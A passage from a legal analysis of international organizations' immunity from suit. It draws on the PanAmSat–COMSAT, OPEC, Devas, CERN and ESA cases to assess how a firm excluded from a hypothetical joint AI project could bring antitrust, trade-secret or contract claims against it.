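Without it, Keenan found too little evidence for a jury and gave judgment to COMSAT in September 1996, the year after Anselmo died. PanAmSat had made that judgment more likely by arguing that the boycott was the real cause of its injury and that COMSAT's other acts were incidental. It appealed only the rulings about the resolution. A three-judge Second Circuit panel upheld them in a few paragraphs in *Alpha Lyracom Space Communications, Inc. v. Comsat Corporation* (1997), less than three weeks after hearing the argument.

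The result is hard to defend as fair. Newman had allowed PanAmSat to sue COMSAT over its commercial conduct, but Keenan then excluded the evidence most likely to explain that conduct. It is reasonable to let a delegate vote without fear of a lawsuit, but the distinction between signatory and common carrier ended up protecting COMSAT in both roles.

### How Intelsat's rivals won outside court

PanAmSat existed only because the US government had already decided to allow competition. In November 1984 President Reagan determined that separate international satellite systems were "in the national interest". Under his determination, a new company had to complete its consultation with Intelsat and could not connect its system to public telephone networks, which gave Intelsat most of its revenue. Congress endorsed both conditions in 1985.

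The restrictions loosened over the next decade. Under American pressure, Intelsat repeatedly found that more competition would not cause it significant economic harm, and by 1992 it objected on economic grounds only to competition in basic telephone service. The FCC planned to lift the last limits on telephone traffic by January 1997. PanAmSat had four satellites by then and covered nearly the whole world. It had built its business on television and private networks because it could not carry ordinary calls. Fiber-optic cables, which reached 37 countries in 1988 and nearly 100 in 1996, hurt Intelsat's telephone business more than PanAmSat did.

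The immunities were harder to remove. The House Commerce Committee's *Communications Satellite Competition and Privatization Act of 1998* (1998), a report on the bill of that name, listed Intelsat's antitrust immunity, tax exemption and government subsidies among the barriers that kept competitors out. The committee believed that the United States' only real means of pressure was access to its own market. Under the bill, the FCC would have restricted Intelsat's business in the United States unless Intelsat became a private company by January 2002.

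That bill did not become law, but the Senate took up a similar one, ORBIT, the next year. At a March 1999 hearing on it, printed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *S. 376, Open-Market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications Act* (2002), PanAmSat's general counsel, James Cuminale, complained that the bill was too weak. He wanted Congress to repeal the Headquarters Agreement and split Intelsat into two competing companies. He called COMSAT's exclusive access to Intelsat a "tollbooth" and cited an FCC finding that COMSAT charged 68% more on average than it paid. AT&T, Motorola, Hughes and several other large companies had helped PanAmSat draft an alternative bill.

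COMSAT's president, Betty Alewine, replied that the 68% figure ignored many of COMSAT's costs. She said its market share was under 20% for voice and data and under 35% for video. The State Department's witness thought legislation was unnecessary because Intelsat's new director general had already promised to privatize it by 2001.

Congress passed the ORBIT Act in March 2000. The section on COMSAT, in the U.S. Code's *47 USC 765a*, has four main rules:

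1. COMSAT gets no immunity under US law from its status as a signatory.
2. It is still not liable for carrying out a "specific, written instruction" from the US government in its dealings with foreign governments and international bodies.
3. If a court finds it liable for something it did as signatory, it pays only a share of the judgment equal to its share of Intelsat when the conduct began.
4. The loss of immunity does not apply to anything it did before March 17, 2000.

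The last rule meant that the act came too late for PanAmSat's old claims. The limit on damages is also more generous to COMSAT than it looks, because members of an antitrust conspiracy are normally each liable for the whole loss, tripled. Under the limit, if COMSAT had owned 19% of Intelsat and a court had awarded $300 million against it, COMSAT would have paid $57 million, and the plaintiff would have had to pursue Intelsat and more than 100 foreign signatories for the rest.

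Intelsat became a private company in 2001 and bought PanAmSat in 2006. The lobbyists' influence is hard to judge, since Intelsat's own managers wanted to privatize and the company was already losing customers to cables. But the act set a deadline for privatization and ensured that COMSAT's immunity ended.

An excluded AI firm could not count on the same success. PanAmSat had the White House on its side from 1984 and a license to operate, so it could earn money while it lobbied. If a joint AI project came with a ban on outside training, the firm's own government would be its main opponent. Congress would also find it harder to dismiss the reasons for the ban, because the project's founders would say they were preventing a catastrophe, whereas Intelsat's test protected revenue, which an economist could argue was bad for customers.

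### How the suit would fare after *Jam*

*Jam* would not help PanAmSat if it sued COMSAT today over the same conduct, because that ruling concerned only the immunity of organizations. Under a separate IOIA rule, people who work for an organization or represent a foreign government in it remain immune for official acts, even commercial ones. That rule did not cover COMSAT, which represented the United States, so COMSAT's immunity depended wholly on the Headquarters Agreement.

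That agreement is more open to attack than the 1991 ruling suggests. It was only an executive agreement, so it would not normally override the Sherman Act, a problem Newman did not discuss. His view that Congress never meant to expose COMSAT to antitrust suits partly solves it, but a judge today might want clearer evidence in the text of a statute.

Intelsat itself would now be a more promising defendant for PanAmSat, because selling satellite capacity is plainly commercial and Intelsat had its headquarters in Washington. Intelsat would answer that its agreements gave it more immunity than the IOIA does. But the FSIA preserves only international agreements that were already in force when Congress passed it on October 21, 1976. The Headquarters Agreement came into force about a month later, on November 24, according to a later protocol on Intelsat's immunities published on the Dutch government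 website wetten.overheid.nl (1983). Intelsat could fall back on its 1973 agreement, but that promised only "appropriate" immunities. In the Cuban doctors' case against PAHO, the D.C. Circuit refused to apply a promise of "necessary" immunities because it was too vague.

Assuming that Intelsat had only restrictive immunity, a court would have to sort PanAmSat's allegations into commercial and governmental ones:

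- **Pricing.** Selling below cost to drive out a competitor is something private companies do, so this claim should survive.
- **Delayed consultations.** Intelsat was reviewing an outsider's plans under a treaty, which no private company can do. A court that followed *Rosenkrantz*, the case about contractors whom a development bank had punished, would probably find Intelsat immune.
- **The boycott resolution.** An agreement among businesses to shut out a competitor is commercial, and antitrust law makes the agreement itself illegal. The doctors' claim against PAHO survived for a similar reason. But many signatories could carry out the boycott by refusing landing rights, and only governments can do that.

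PanAmSat would do best to focus on what the signatories did as customers. If they had promised each other not to buy capacity from PanAmSat, a court could hardly call that promise an act of government. PanAmSat would still have to show the link to the United States that the FSIA requires. That would be easier if the signatories had voted in Washington.

The resolution might also be usable as evidence. Keenan excluded it because the signatories were immune from legal process, and that reason would be much weaker in a suit against an organization that was not immune from the claim. The IOIA would still protect Intelsat's archives, but PanAmSat already had the documents it needed most.

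### Who would be COMSAT in an AI project?

A joint AI project modeled on Intelsat would need companies with chips, data centers and experienced researchers. Each member government might name a company to invest in the project and vote in its meetings. The United States could choose an AI developer such as OpenAI or a cloud provider such as Microsoft. An excluded firm would probably already compete with that company or buy computing power from it.

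Taking part in an international AI project would not by itself make a company immune from suit. COMSAT won because the 1973 agreement called for immunity for signatories and because Congress had created COMSAT to represent the country. An AI developer could make both arguments if a statute named it as the US participant and the project's agreements protected participants, but it could make neither if the project merely hired it. The project's founders might well offer this protection, since no company would want to face antitrust suits over votes that the government had told it to cast.

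Suppose the United States names a cloud provider as its representative, and the participants vote not to rent computing power to outside AI developers. The provider then cancels an excluded firm's contract for the following year. The firm could sue over the cancellation, because the provider was acting as a seller, and it should win if the contract did not allow the provider to cancel. But if the provider had declined to renew the contract, the firm would need to prove that the refusal was part of an agreement, because a company acting alone can usually choose its customers. Under the 1997 ruling, the firm could not use the vote as proof of that agreement.

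The same rule might harm a trade secrets claim even more. Suppose the project lets outsiders apply for permission to train a model, as Intelsat did for new satellite systems. The firm describes its training methods in its application, and the US participant, a rival developer, reads it. A year later, the rival releases a product that seems to use those methods. The rival would not be immune for selling the product, because that is ordinary business. But to win, the firm would have to show how the rival learned the methods, and the rival would argue that anything its staff saw in the project's meetings could not be used as evidence.

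The firm would be best protected if the participant's two roles were kept apart from the start. Congress could require the participant to use separate staff for the project and forbid those staff to share outsiders' information with its commercial teams. If the participant broke that rule, the firm could point to a violation of a statute. The firm should also ask for a clause that lets courts consider evidence of what happened in the project's meetings, even where nobody can sue over it.

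Congress waited 38 years after creating COMSAT to pass section 765a, but it could include a similar rule in the law approving an AI project. Requiring a specific, written instruction would be especially useful, because a participant that wanted to shut out a competitor would have to persuade an official to sign an order, which a congressional committee could later ask to see. The firm should oppose the limit on damages, which would leave it to seek most of its compensation from foreign companies.

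Even that rule might not help the firm much if the government wanted it excluded. If the United States controlled the project, as in Forethought's design, US officials could easily put each exclusion in writing. The participant would then be protected again, and the firm would have to sue the US government over the instruction.

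## The antitrust suit against OPEC: bodies with no US statutory immunity

An organization that no president has designated under the IOIA has no immunity under that statute, but it can still be hard to sue. OPEC, the oil exporters' organization, has not been designated, and could not be under the present law, because the United States does not take part in it. Yet OPEC has repeatedly defeated American antitrust suits, mostly because the plaintiffs could not find a lawful way to deliver the court papers. An excluded firm could have the same problem with a joint AI project in Geneva.

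### A gas station against an oil cartel

Prewitt Enterprises, which bought gasoline to resell at a Texaco station in Birmingham, Alabama, sued OPEC in federal court there in 2000. It sued on behalf of itself and everyone who had indirectly bought petroleum products in the United States since March 1999. Prewitt alleged that OPEC had organized agreements among its members and other producers to limit oil exports and keep prices high. It asked for a court order against the agreements rather than damages, which federal antitrust law generally reserves for direct buyers.

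In *Prewitt Enterprises, Inc. v. Organization of Petroleum Exporting Countries* (2003), the Eleventh Circuit recounts that the court clerk sent the complaint by registered mail to OPEC's headquarters in Vienna. OPEC's staff signed for it, stamped it "received" and passed it around several departments, and the secretary general decided to do nothing. OPEC did not appear in court, so the trial court entered a default judgment. It found that OPEC, its members and four other countries (Norway, Mexico, Russia and Oman) had conspired to fix oil prices, affecting American trade by $80–120 million a day. It ordered OPEC to stop making or carrying out such agreements for twelve months.

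OPEC then appeared for the first time and argued that Prewitt had never properly served it with the complaint. The trial court agreed, so it canceled the judgment and the order and dismissed the case. It also refused to let Prewitt try another way of delivering the papers. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Alabama, upheld the dismissal and the refusal in December 2003.

OPEC lost nothing by not responding to the suit. A firm that wins a default judgment against a treaty body may lose it if the body later shows that service was invalid.

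### Why the registered letter did not count

Service is the formal delivery of a summons and complaint to the defendant. Without valid service, an American court has no power over a defendant, even one that knows about the case. The FSIA has its own rules for serving foreign states, but both sides agreed that neither the FSIA nor the IOIA applied to OPEC. Judge Rosemary Barkett therefore treated OPEC as an unincorporated association, a category that includes labor unions and farmers' cooperatives, and applied the ordinary rules for serving such an association abroad.

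Those rules, in Rule 4 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, offered Prewitt three routes:

1. **A treaty on service.** The United States belonged to the Hague Service Convention, under which countries deliver each other's court papers, but Austria did not.
2. **A method that fits local law.** The clerk may send papers by mail that requires a signed receipt, unless the foreign country's law prohibits it.
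3. **Any other method the court orders,** unless an international agreement prohibits it.

OPEC's headquarters agreement with Austria blocked the second route. The agreement, which Austria had made part of its national law, forbids serving legal papers inside the headquarters without the secretary general's express consent. Another Austrian statute requires the foreign ministry to handle service on any organization with immunity. Prewitt then suggested serving OPEC by fax or e-mail under the third route, but Barkett held that this would be "a substantial affront to Austrian law".

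The ruling on registered mail follows from the text of Rule 4. The ruling on fax and e-mail is more debatable, because the third route has no exception for methods that break local law. Under the official notes to the rule, judges need only minimize the offense to that law. Barkett accepted that, on different facts, another court might order service that violated foreign law. She distinguished a case in which a judge had allowed e-mail service on an internet company in Costa Rica, partly because that company did business in the United States and had evaded service there.

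That distinction should help an excluded firm. OPEC coordinates its members' policies while the members sell the oil, but a joint AI project would probably sell American customers access to its models over the internet.

OPEC's agreement with Austria in effect protected it from a lawsuit in Alabama, even though the United States had no part in the agreement. Such clauses are common. The Eleventh Circuit found similar ones in the UN food agency's headquarters agreement and in the US government's agreement with the Organization of American States, which is based in Washington. So even in version A, the project might be able to turn away a process server at its door. But such a clause covers only the premises, and the company could have the papers handed to one of the project's officers elsewhere in the country.

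### Serving OPEC's American lawyers

In 2012, the advocacy group Freedom Watch also sued OPEC in Washington, over gasoline prices, and delivered the complaint to Vienna by hand and by Austrian mail. In *Freedom Watch, Inc. v. Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries* (2014), Judge Sri Srinivasan of the D.C. Circuit held that neither delivery was valid service. However, Freedom Watch had also proposed serving OPEC through OPEC's US law firm, White & Case, and the trial judge had not considered whether to order this under the third route. Srinivasan sent the case back for him to consider it, adding that a judge may order service by that route even if it breaks foreign law, but does not have to.

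In *Freedom Watch, Inc. v. Organization of Petroleum Exporting Countries* (2015), Judge Reggie Walton of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused to allow service on OPEC through a law firm in the United States. He reasoned that Rule 4(f) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers only service outside the country. He also accepted that OPEC's headquarters agreement was an "international agreement", so its ban on service applied to court-ordered service under Rule 4(f)(3) too.

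If other courts adopted the second reason, an organization and its host state could agree to block all service abroad. But Walton's opinion is weak precedent, because Freedom Watch left nearly all of OPEC's arguments unanswered, so he treated them as conceded. He said he might have rejected the argument about the headquarters agreement if Freedom Watch had offered convincing authority against it. Several other courts have allowed plaintiffs to serve foreign defendants through their American lawyers. A well-funded AI company with an expert on Swiss law could reasonably hope for a better result.

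Austria has since joined the Hague Service Convention, and a central authority there now handles service requests from abroad, according to *Austria Code of Civil Procedure (Zivilprozessordnung)*, a guide from the process-serving company Undisputed Legal. This probably would not have helped Prewitt, because the Austrian authorities would still have had to respect the headquarters agreement.

### The machinists' union and the act of state doctrine

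The first antitrust suit against OPEC got further, because the plaintiff also sued the member states. In December 1978 the International Association of Machinists, an American labor union, accused OPEC and its thirteen members of fixing prices. The trial judge in California soon dropped OPEC from the case because the union had not properly served it. The member states refused to appear. Under the FSIA, a court can enter a default judgment against a foreign state only if the plaintiff proves its case, so the judge held a trial, with experts on economics and international relations.

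The judge ruled for the absent states, partly because he thought they were immune. The union had described their activity as fixing prices for profit, which is commercial, but he saw it as setting the terms on which a natural resource could leave a country's territory, which only governments do.

The appeals court avoided that question. In the Ninth Circuit's *International Association of Machinists and Aerospace Workers v. OPEC* (1981), Judge Herbert Choy relied instead on the act of state doctrine, under which American courts do not judge what a foreign government does within its own territory. The doctrine is separate from immunity, and even a private company can raise it as a defense. Choy thought it allowed judges to consider a government's purpose, which the FSIA does not. An injunction would in effect tell foreign states how to use their own oil, and a ruling in OPEC's favor could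 strengthen its bargaining position with American diplomats. He also found no international consensus that cartels were wrong.

A joint AI project could make each of these arguments. Its members would regard control of frontier AI as at least as important as oil, and many countries would have approved the arrangement that the firm called a conspiracy. But two later Supreme Court decisions make both judges' reasoning much less useful, as Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* explains. *W.S. Kirkpatrick & Co. v. Environmental Tectonics* (1990) limited the act of state doctrine to cases in which a court must decide whether a foreign government's act is valid, so embarrassing a foreign government is no longer enough. *Weltover*, the case about Argentina's bonds, undercuts the trial judge's view that the states were immune, since private companies can limit their production too.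 Justice Antonin Scalia, who had represented the OPEC countries in the machinists' appeal when he was a law professor, wrote both opinions.

Some courts have continued to protect OPEC's policies since then. In *Spectrum Stores v. Citgo Petroleum* (2011), gasoline retailers accused oil companies of conspiring with OPEC members. The Fifth Circuit dismissed the case under the act of state doctrine and a related rule that leaves political questions to the other branches.

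The company's antitrust claim would be fairly safe from the act of state doctrine under *Kirkpatrick* if it challenged only the project's deals with chipmakers and cloud providers, because a court could hold that the deals broke American law without declaring any foreign government's act invalid. The claim would be at greater risk if the company asked the court to strike down Japan's training ban or Britain's refusal of a license. The doctrine does not protect the American ban, because that is not the act of a foreign state.

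Congress could settle the matter by statute. Senators from both parties have proposed a bill, NOPEC, that would let the US government sue oil cartels and would stop courts from dismissing such cases under the act of state doctrine.

### Personal jurisdiction after *Devas*

A court also needs personal jurisdiction, which is power over the defendant. Normally the defendant must have "minimum contacts" with the place where the court sits, such as sales or an office. In 2025 the Supreme Court held, in a dispute between two Indian companies, that the FSIA does not require such contacts.

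Antrix, which belongs to the Indian government, sells the services of India's space program. In 2005 it agreed to build two satellites and lease capacity on them to Devas, a private company. It canceled the deal in 2011 because the government wanted the radio spectrum for itself. Arbitrators awarded Devas $562.5 million, and a federal court in Washington State turned the award, with interest, into a $1.29 billion judgment. The Ninth Circuit threw the judgment out because Antrix had too few contacts with the United States.

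The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *CC/Devas (Mauritius) Ltd. v. Antrix Corp. Ltd.* (2025). It held that a court has personal jurisdiction over a foreign state whenever an exception to immunity applies and the plaintiff has served the state under the FSIA's rules. Justice Samuel Alito pointed out that the statute does not mention minimum contacts. Some exceptions, such as the one for commercial activity, still require a link to the United States.

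Alito did not decide whether the Constitution itself requires minimum contacts. On August 12, 2026, the Ninth Circuit held in *Devas Multimedia Private Ltd. v. Antrix Corp. Ltd* (2026) that jurisdiction over Antrix was constitutional because it was reasonable. The judges considered the United States' interest in the case, the burden on Antrix, and Devas's interest in getting relief. The law firm Freshfields notes in *Devas v. Antrix* (2026) that they did not consider Antrix's contacts at all. They were following *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025), in which the Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment limits federal courts less strictly than the Fourteenth limits state courts. Devas has still not collected its award. Indian courts have set the award aside, and the trial court must now decide whether that matters.

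*Devas* does not clearly help anyone who sues a treaty body. The provision that Alito interpreted covers "a foreign state" and requires service under the FSIA, and the D.C. Circuit and the Eleventh Circuit both refused to apply the FSIA's service rules to OPEC. Whether *Devas* helps plaintiffs who sue designated organizations is also uncertain, because *Jam* gave those organizations the immunity of foreign states but did not decide how plaintiffs should serve them.

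If the ordinary rules apply, the result may differ among the four claims. The antitrust and trade secrets claims can rest on federal statutes, so the company could argue for the easier test in *Fuld*. The contract and interference claims rest on state law, and for those a federal court usually requires the project to have contacts with the state where the court sits. The company could probably show those contacts if the project had negotiated the software license or sought customers there.

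### Could the project be its members' joint agency?

A treaty body without a designation might still be immune under the FSIA, which protects a foreign state's "agency or instrumentality" as well as the state itself. A separate legal entity qualifies if it is an organ of a foreign state or if "a foreign state" owns most of it. The text is in the singular, but courts have allowed several states to combine their shares. In *Mangattu v. M/V Ibn Hayyan* (1994), the Fifth Circuit held that a shipping company owned by six Gulf states was their agency.

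The nearest precedent for a treaty body is *European Community v. RJR Nabisco* (2014). The European Community, now part of the European Union, sued an American tobacco company over money laundering. In deciding whether a federal court could hear some of its claims, the Second Circuit held that the Community counted as an agency of a foreign state. The Supreme Court later reversed the decision on a different issue.

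Treating treaty bodies as agencies of their member states has some logic, because states should not lose all protection by acting together. But if every treaty body automatically had that status, most organizations would hardly have needed the IOIA's immunity from suit after the FSIA passed in 1976. The president's power to revoke that immunity would also mean little, since an organization that lost its IOIA designation could claim the same protection under the FSIA. The Eleventh Circuit did not settle the question, because it said that OPEC was not a foreign state or a political subdivision of one but did not discuss whether it was an agency.

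The argument works badly for a project designed like Forethought's. The United States is not a foreign state in its own courts, so if it owned 52% of the project, foreign states would own only 48%. The project would have to argue that it was an "organ" of its foreign members even though the United States controlled it.

Winning the argument could also hurt the project. An agency has only restrictive immunity, and a plaintiff can use *Devas* and the FSIA's service rules against it. Where no treaty on service applies, those rules let a court clerk serve an agency abroad by mail that requires a signed receipt, and they make no exception for countries that prohibit this. If OPEC had been its members' agency, Prewitt's registered letter might have been enough to serve it.

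The project could also ask the State Department to support its claim to immunity. Before 1976, the department told judges when a foreign state should be immune, and judges generally followed its advice. The Supreme Court held in *Samantar v. Yousuf* (2010) that the FSIA had not replaced this practice for foreign officials. An undesignated organization could argue that the practice survives for organizations too, particularly if the US government supported its request.

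### CERN's missing immunity

CERN, which no president has designated, is a current example of this gap. It works with several American laboratories, but the United States is only an observer on its governing council. CERN's agreements with Switzerland and France do not bind American courts.

The U.S. House of Representatives passed the *PARTNER Act*, H.R. 4490, the bill on CERN's immunity, on September 2, 2025. It also covers the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, the Pacific Islands Forum and the Caribbean Community. Senator James Risch and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill in the U.S. Senate, the *PARTNER with ASEAN, CERN, and PIF Act* (2025), S. 1579, which the Foreign Relations Committee sent to the full Senate without changes on June 18, 2025. It was still on the Senate's calendar on September 1, 2026, according to PolicySoup's bill tracker, *PARTNER with ASEAN, CERN, and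 PIF Act*. Neither bill appears to have become law, and each will lapse if Congress has not passed it by January 3, 2027, when the current Congress ends.

The sponsors did not mention any lawsuit against CERN. In the House debate printed in the Congressional Record, Representative Castro said that CERN and the other bodies lacked the basic legal protections that the United States gives to similar institutions. Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who spent more than two decades at Fermilab, a national laboratory in Illinois, said the bill would allow CERN to send its scientists to help in person with the neutrino experiment in the United States. CERN has apparently managed for decades without American immunity, and its supporters want immunity now because CERN is taking on more work in the country.

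In March 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued CERN and the US Department of Energy in federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's new particle accelerator, which they feared could create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. They argued that the US government should have completed an environmental review. In *Sancho v. Department of Energy* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case about two weeks after the collider started up. The law required a review only for "major federal actions", and the collider did not qualify because the United States had contributed $531 million, less than a tenth of the cost, and did not control the project. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010, mainly because the feared harm was too speculative. Neither ruling depended on whether CERN was immune.

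Gillmor's reason would not protect a US government that held most of the votes in a joint AI project, and an excluded firm's losses would not be speculative. But environmental law does not protect a company's revenue, so the firm would have to sue under a different statute to challenge the government's part in the project.

### Version B without a designation

Suppose the project is in Geneva, as in version B, but it is not designated by the president and its treaty gives it no immunity that American courts will apply. It could lack a designation because the president delayed the order or a successor revoked it. If the project was also not an agency of its members, the company would not need an exception to immunity. It would not have to argue over the gravamen, and even a decision that looked like regulation would not automatically be immune. The antitrust claim would still need an effect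 in the United States, because a 1982 statute requires one when the conduct took place abroad.

Service would then be the main obstacle. Switzerland belongs to the Hague Service Convention but does not accept service by mail, and serving foreign court papers there without permission can be a crime. The company would have to send its complaint through the Swiss authorities, which would probably refuse to deliver it if the project's headquarters agreement had a clause like OPEC's.

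The contract claim is the simplest to handle, because the software license could name an agent in New York to accept court papers for the project and include the project's consent to a particular court. For the other three claims, the company should look for a sales office or a senior manager in the United States, because it could serve either one without involving Switzerland. If the project had nobody in the country, the company could ask the judge to allow service on the project's American lawyers. It should ask early and provide evidence of Swiss law, because Freedom Watch spent three years in court and never managed to serve OPEC.

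If the United States had stayed out of the project, American law would probably contain no training ban, so the project could not blame the ban for the company's losses. But the project might also have fewer staff and less property in the United States.

If Congress later passed a law like the CERN bills for the project, the company should not simply oppose it. Both bills let the president set "terms and conditions" on the immunity, and under a similar law the president could require the project to keep an agent in the United States to accept court papers. The company might then find it easier to sue the project over its commercial activities than if the project were undesignated and could not be served.

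## CERN and ESA in European courts

A company that could not sue the Geneva project in an American court could try a Swiss one. Swiss judges would probably dismiss its suit, because they give international organizations absolute immunity even in commercial disputes. But Switzerland, like nearly every other European country, has joined the European Convention on Human Rights, whose Article 6 gives everyone the right to bring civil claims before a court. European judges therefore ask whether a plaintiff blocked by immunity has any other fair way to be heard, a question that made no difference to the American judges in the Haitian cholera case.

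### CERN's agreements with its hosts and members

CERN's laboratory lies across the border between Switzerland and France. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court's *CERN's jurisdictional immunity despite arbitration clause* describes the main terms of CERN's 1955 headquarters agreement with Switzerland. CERN is immune from every form of legal action unless its Council, in which the member states sit, or someone the Council has authorized formally waives the immunity. Nobody may seize its property, wherever it is and whoever holds it. France made a separate agreement with CERN in 1965, when the site first extended onto French land, and revised it in 1972.

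These agreements bind only the two host states. CERN's *Protocol on the privileges and immunities* (2004), in force since 2007, gives CERN immunity in the other countries that join it. The protocol protects CERN only "in the exercise of its official activities" and has four exceptions. A court may hear a case if:

1. the Council waives immunity in that particular case;
2. it concerns an accident or traffic offense involving a CERN vehicle;
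3. someone wants to enforce an award from an arbitration that the protocol provides for;
4. CERN itself started the lawsuit, and the other side is making a directly related counterclaim.

The protocol's exception for arbitration awards may not extend to collecting them. A separate paragraph protects CERN's property and has no such exception, so CERN could argue that a court may confirm an award but may not seize a bank account to pay it. The protocol's exceptions also help little in Geneva, because a host agreement prevails where it conflicts with the protocol, and the immunity clause of the 1955 host agreement makes an exception only for waiver.

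Limiting immunity to official activities would do little to restrain a joint AI project. CERN exists to do basic research, so a court might decide that selling software to banks was not one of its official activities. But the founders of an AI project could list the sale of AI services among its purposes, which would make every such sale an official activity.

CERN has a duty to settle disputes in return for its immunity. Article 24 of the Swiss agreement requires it to make suitable arrangements for disputes over its contracts and for other private-law disputes, which would include many complaints from people who have no contract with it. Under the protocol, CERN must put an arbitration clause in every written contract except those with its staff, and must also provide for claims over damage it causes outside any contract. Any method it uses must be timely, fair, impartial and binding. But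 outsiders have no permanent court to go to, and CERN largely decides how to handle claims that no contract covers.

A firm could not get around this by complaining to a regulator. In a statement about the EU's data protection law, CERN says that it is not subject to any national jurisdiction and handles personal data only under its own rules. An AI project with the same status could tell a competition authority that it, too, is outside national jurisdiction.

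### The tunnel builders who wanted more money

In 1983 CERN hired five construction companies, known together as Groupement Fougerolle, to dig a 27-kilometer circular tunnel for a new particle accelerator. The work ran into difficulties, and in May 1986 the companies began arbitration, asking for another 430 million Swiss francs. In December 1991 the arbitrators ordered CERN to pay 44.6 million francs, about a tenth of that amount, for the cost of speeding up the work.

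The companies asked the Swiss Federal Supreme Court to annul the award, and CERN claimed immunity. In December 1992 the court refused to consider the request. It held that restrictive immunity is a rule for states. An organization's immunity comes from a treaty, not from general international law, and an organization has no territory of its own where it would be safe from other countries' courts.

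The companies' other difficulty was the arbitration clause. A state that agrees to arbitration usually gives up its immunity from related court proceedings, but the court held that an international organization keeps its immunity unless it agrees that a national law will govern the arbitration or its headquarters agreement provides otherwise. Under CERN's standard contract terms, a new tribunal would hear each dispute, and its decision would be final. If the two sides could not agree on a chair, the president of the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears staff complaints against many international bodies, would choose one. The court thought CERN had designed this system to keep Swiss judges out of its contract disputes.

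The argument about territory explains why CERN needs protection from its host, but not why it needs protection in a dispute over a construction bill. The ruling also doesn't really address Judge Sloviter's later point, in the ESA software case, that a group of states deserves no more protection than one state. Legal scholars have also criticized the ruling's treatment of arbitration. According to the Swiss Federal Supreme Court's *Access to court and immunity of CERN under Article 6 ECHR* (2004), Emmanuel Gaillard argued that an organization that agrees to arbitrate should, in good faith, accept the court proceedings that go with it. Walter Habscheid thought the ruling left CERN's contractors with no legal protection. He overstated the problem, since the companies had just won 44.6 million francs, but no court could have corrected the arbitrators if they had been biased.

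### Can Switzerland make CERN arbitrate?

The companies had also claimed 28.3 million francs for their subcontractors' work. The first tribunal rejected this because the subcontractors had not taken part in the arbitration and the companies had no standing to claim for them. The companies then got six subcontractors to transfer their claims and started a second arbitration. In 1997 that tribunal decided it had no jurisdiction, because CERN's arbitration clause did not cover the claims of firms that had no contract with CERN. The companies asked for a third arbitration, and CERN refused.

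The companies then asked the Swiss foreign ministry to make CERN comply with its duty under Article 24. The dispute reached the Swiss cabinet, the Federal Council, which decided it in January 2004. *Extrait d’une décision du Conseil fédéral du 14 janvier 2004* (2004) states that Article 24 does not oblige CERN to arbitrate every claim, because CERN must be able to protect itself from malicious or unjustified ones. The cabinet blamed the companies for never saying clearly in the first arbitration whether they were claiming their own losses or the subcontractors'. It added that no Swiss company has a right to its government's help against an international organization, and that the government may refuse as long as it does not act arbitrarily.

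The companies appealed to the Federal Supreme Court and lost again in July 2004, but two parts of the judgment could help an excluded firm. A Swiss statute barred appeals in matters of foreign relations, but the court heard this one because Article 6 of the Convention required it to. The court also interpreted CERN's duty to settle disputes in the light of Article 6. So a firm that a Geneva project refused to arbitrate with could ask the Swiss government to act and, if the government declined, take it to court. This would be slow; the companies spent more than five years on it.

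They lost because two arbitration tribunals had already heard them. The court ruled this way even though neither tribunal had decided whether CERN owed the money for the subcontractors' work. A firm that no tribunal had heard would have a stronger case.

Another of the companies' complaints is much closer to that of an excluded AI firm. In March 1998 they asked CERN to arbitrate over its decision to drop them from the list of firms allowed to bid for construction work on the Large Hadron Collider. CERN also refused this request. The Federal Supreme Court might have decided whether a firm shut out of a project has a right to a hearing, but the companies gave so few facts that the judges did not know how the selection worked or whether the exclusion was final. They therefore declared this part of the appeal inadmissible. An AI firm in the same situation should set out the selection rules, its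 application and the project's reasons in detail from the start.

### Two programmers at ESA

The leading case on immunity and human rights began in Darmstadt, Germany, where ESA runs its spacecraft control center. Richard Waite and Terry Kennedy, two British systems programmers, worked there from 1977. They were never on ESA's payroll. A British company supplied them at first, then an Irish one, and they were later paid through companies they set up themselves. In October 1990 the Irish company told them their contracts would expire at the end of the year.

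The programmers sued ESA in a German labor court. Under German law, a business that uses workers hired out without the required permit can become their legal employer, and the programmers argued that ESA had become theirs. ESA claimed immunity under its convention, and three levels of German labor courts agreed. The programmers also asked the German and British governments to support a waiver. Britain did not reply, and Germany referred them to ESA's internal Appeals Board. In December 1992 ESA's Council refused to waive immunity. Judge Cooper in New Jersey later treated the Council's duty to waive immunity in some cases as a waiver, but the German courts required an actual decision.

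The programmers then complained to the European Court of Human Rights. That court hears complaints against states, not organizations, so the defendant was Germany. In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), the court considered whether Germany had violated Article 6 by granting ESA immunity.

A state may restrict the right to a court for a legitimate aim if the restriction is proportionate and leaves the essence of the right intact. The judges readily accepted the usual aim of immunity, protecting an organization's independence, as legitimate. On proportionality, they said that states could not escape their human rights duties by handing work to an organization. A "material factor" was therefore whether the programmers had "reasonable alternative means to protect effectively their rights".

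The judges found that the programmers had reasonable alternatives to suing ESA in German courts. ESA had an Appeals Board, independent of its management, that could overturn decisions and award compensation to staff. The programmers could also have sued the companies that hired them out. The court added that Article 6 should not be used to make an organization defend itself in national courts over conditions of employment set by national labor law. All seventeen judges voted for Germany. The European Commission of Human Rights, which screened cases at the time, had reached the same result by only 17 votes to 15.

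The reasoning about the Appeals Board is a little unfair to the programmers. The board heard complaints from staff members, and ESA disputed that the programmers were staff. The judges answered that the board had the power to decide that question and the programmers had never asked it to. An excluded firm would therefore do well to apply to any tribunal the project has, even one that will probably turn it away, because a written refusal is good evidence that the firm had no alternative to going to court.

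### How later courts have used the test

In *Waite and Kennedy* the alternative existed, so the European Court of Human Rights did not have to decide what happens when there is none. The court addressed that question in 2013, in *Stichting Mothers of Srebrenica v. Netherlands*. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces overran Srebrenica, a town that the UN had declared a safe area and Dutch peacekeepers were supposed to protect, and murdered some 8,000 men and boys. Relatives of the victims sued the UN and the Dutch state in the Netherlands. The Dutch courts held the UN immune, and the relatives took their case to the European Court of Human Rights.

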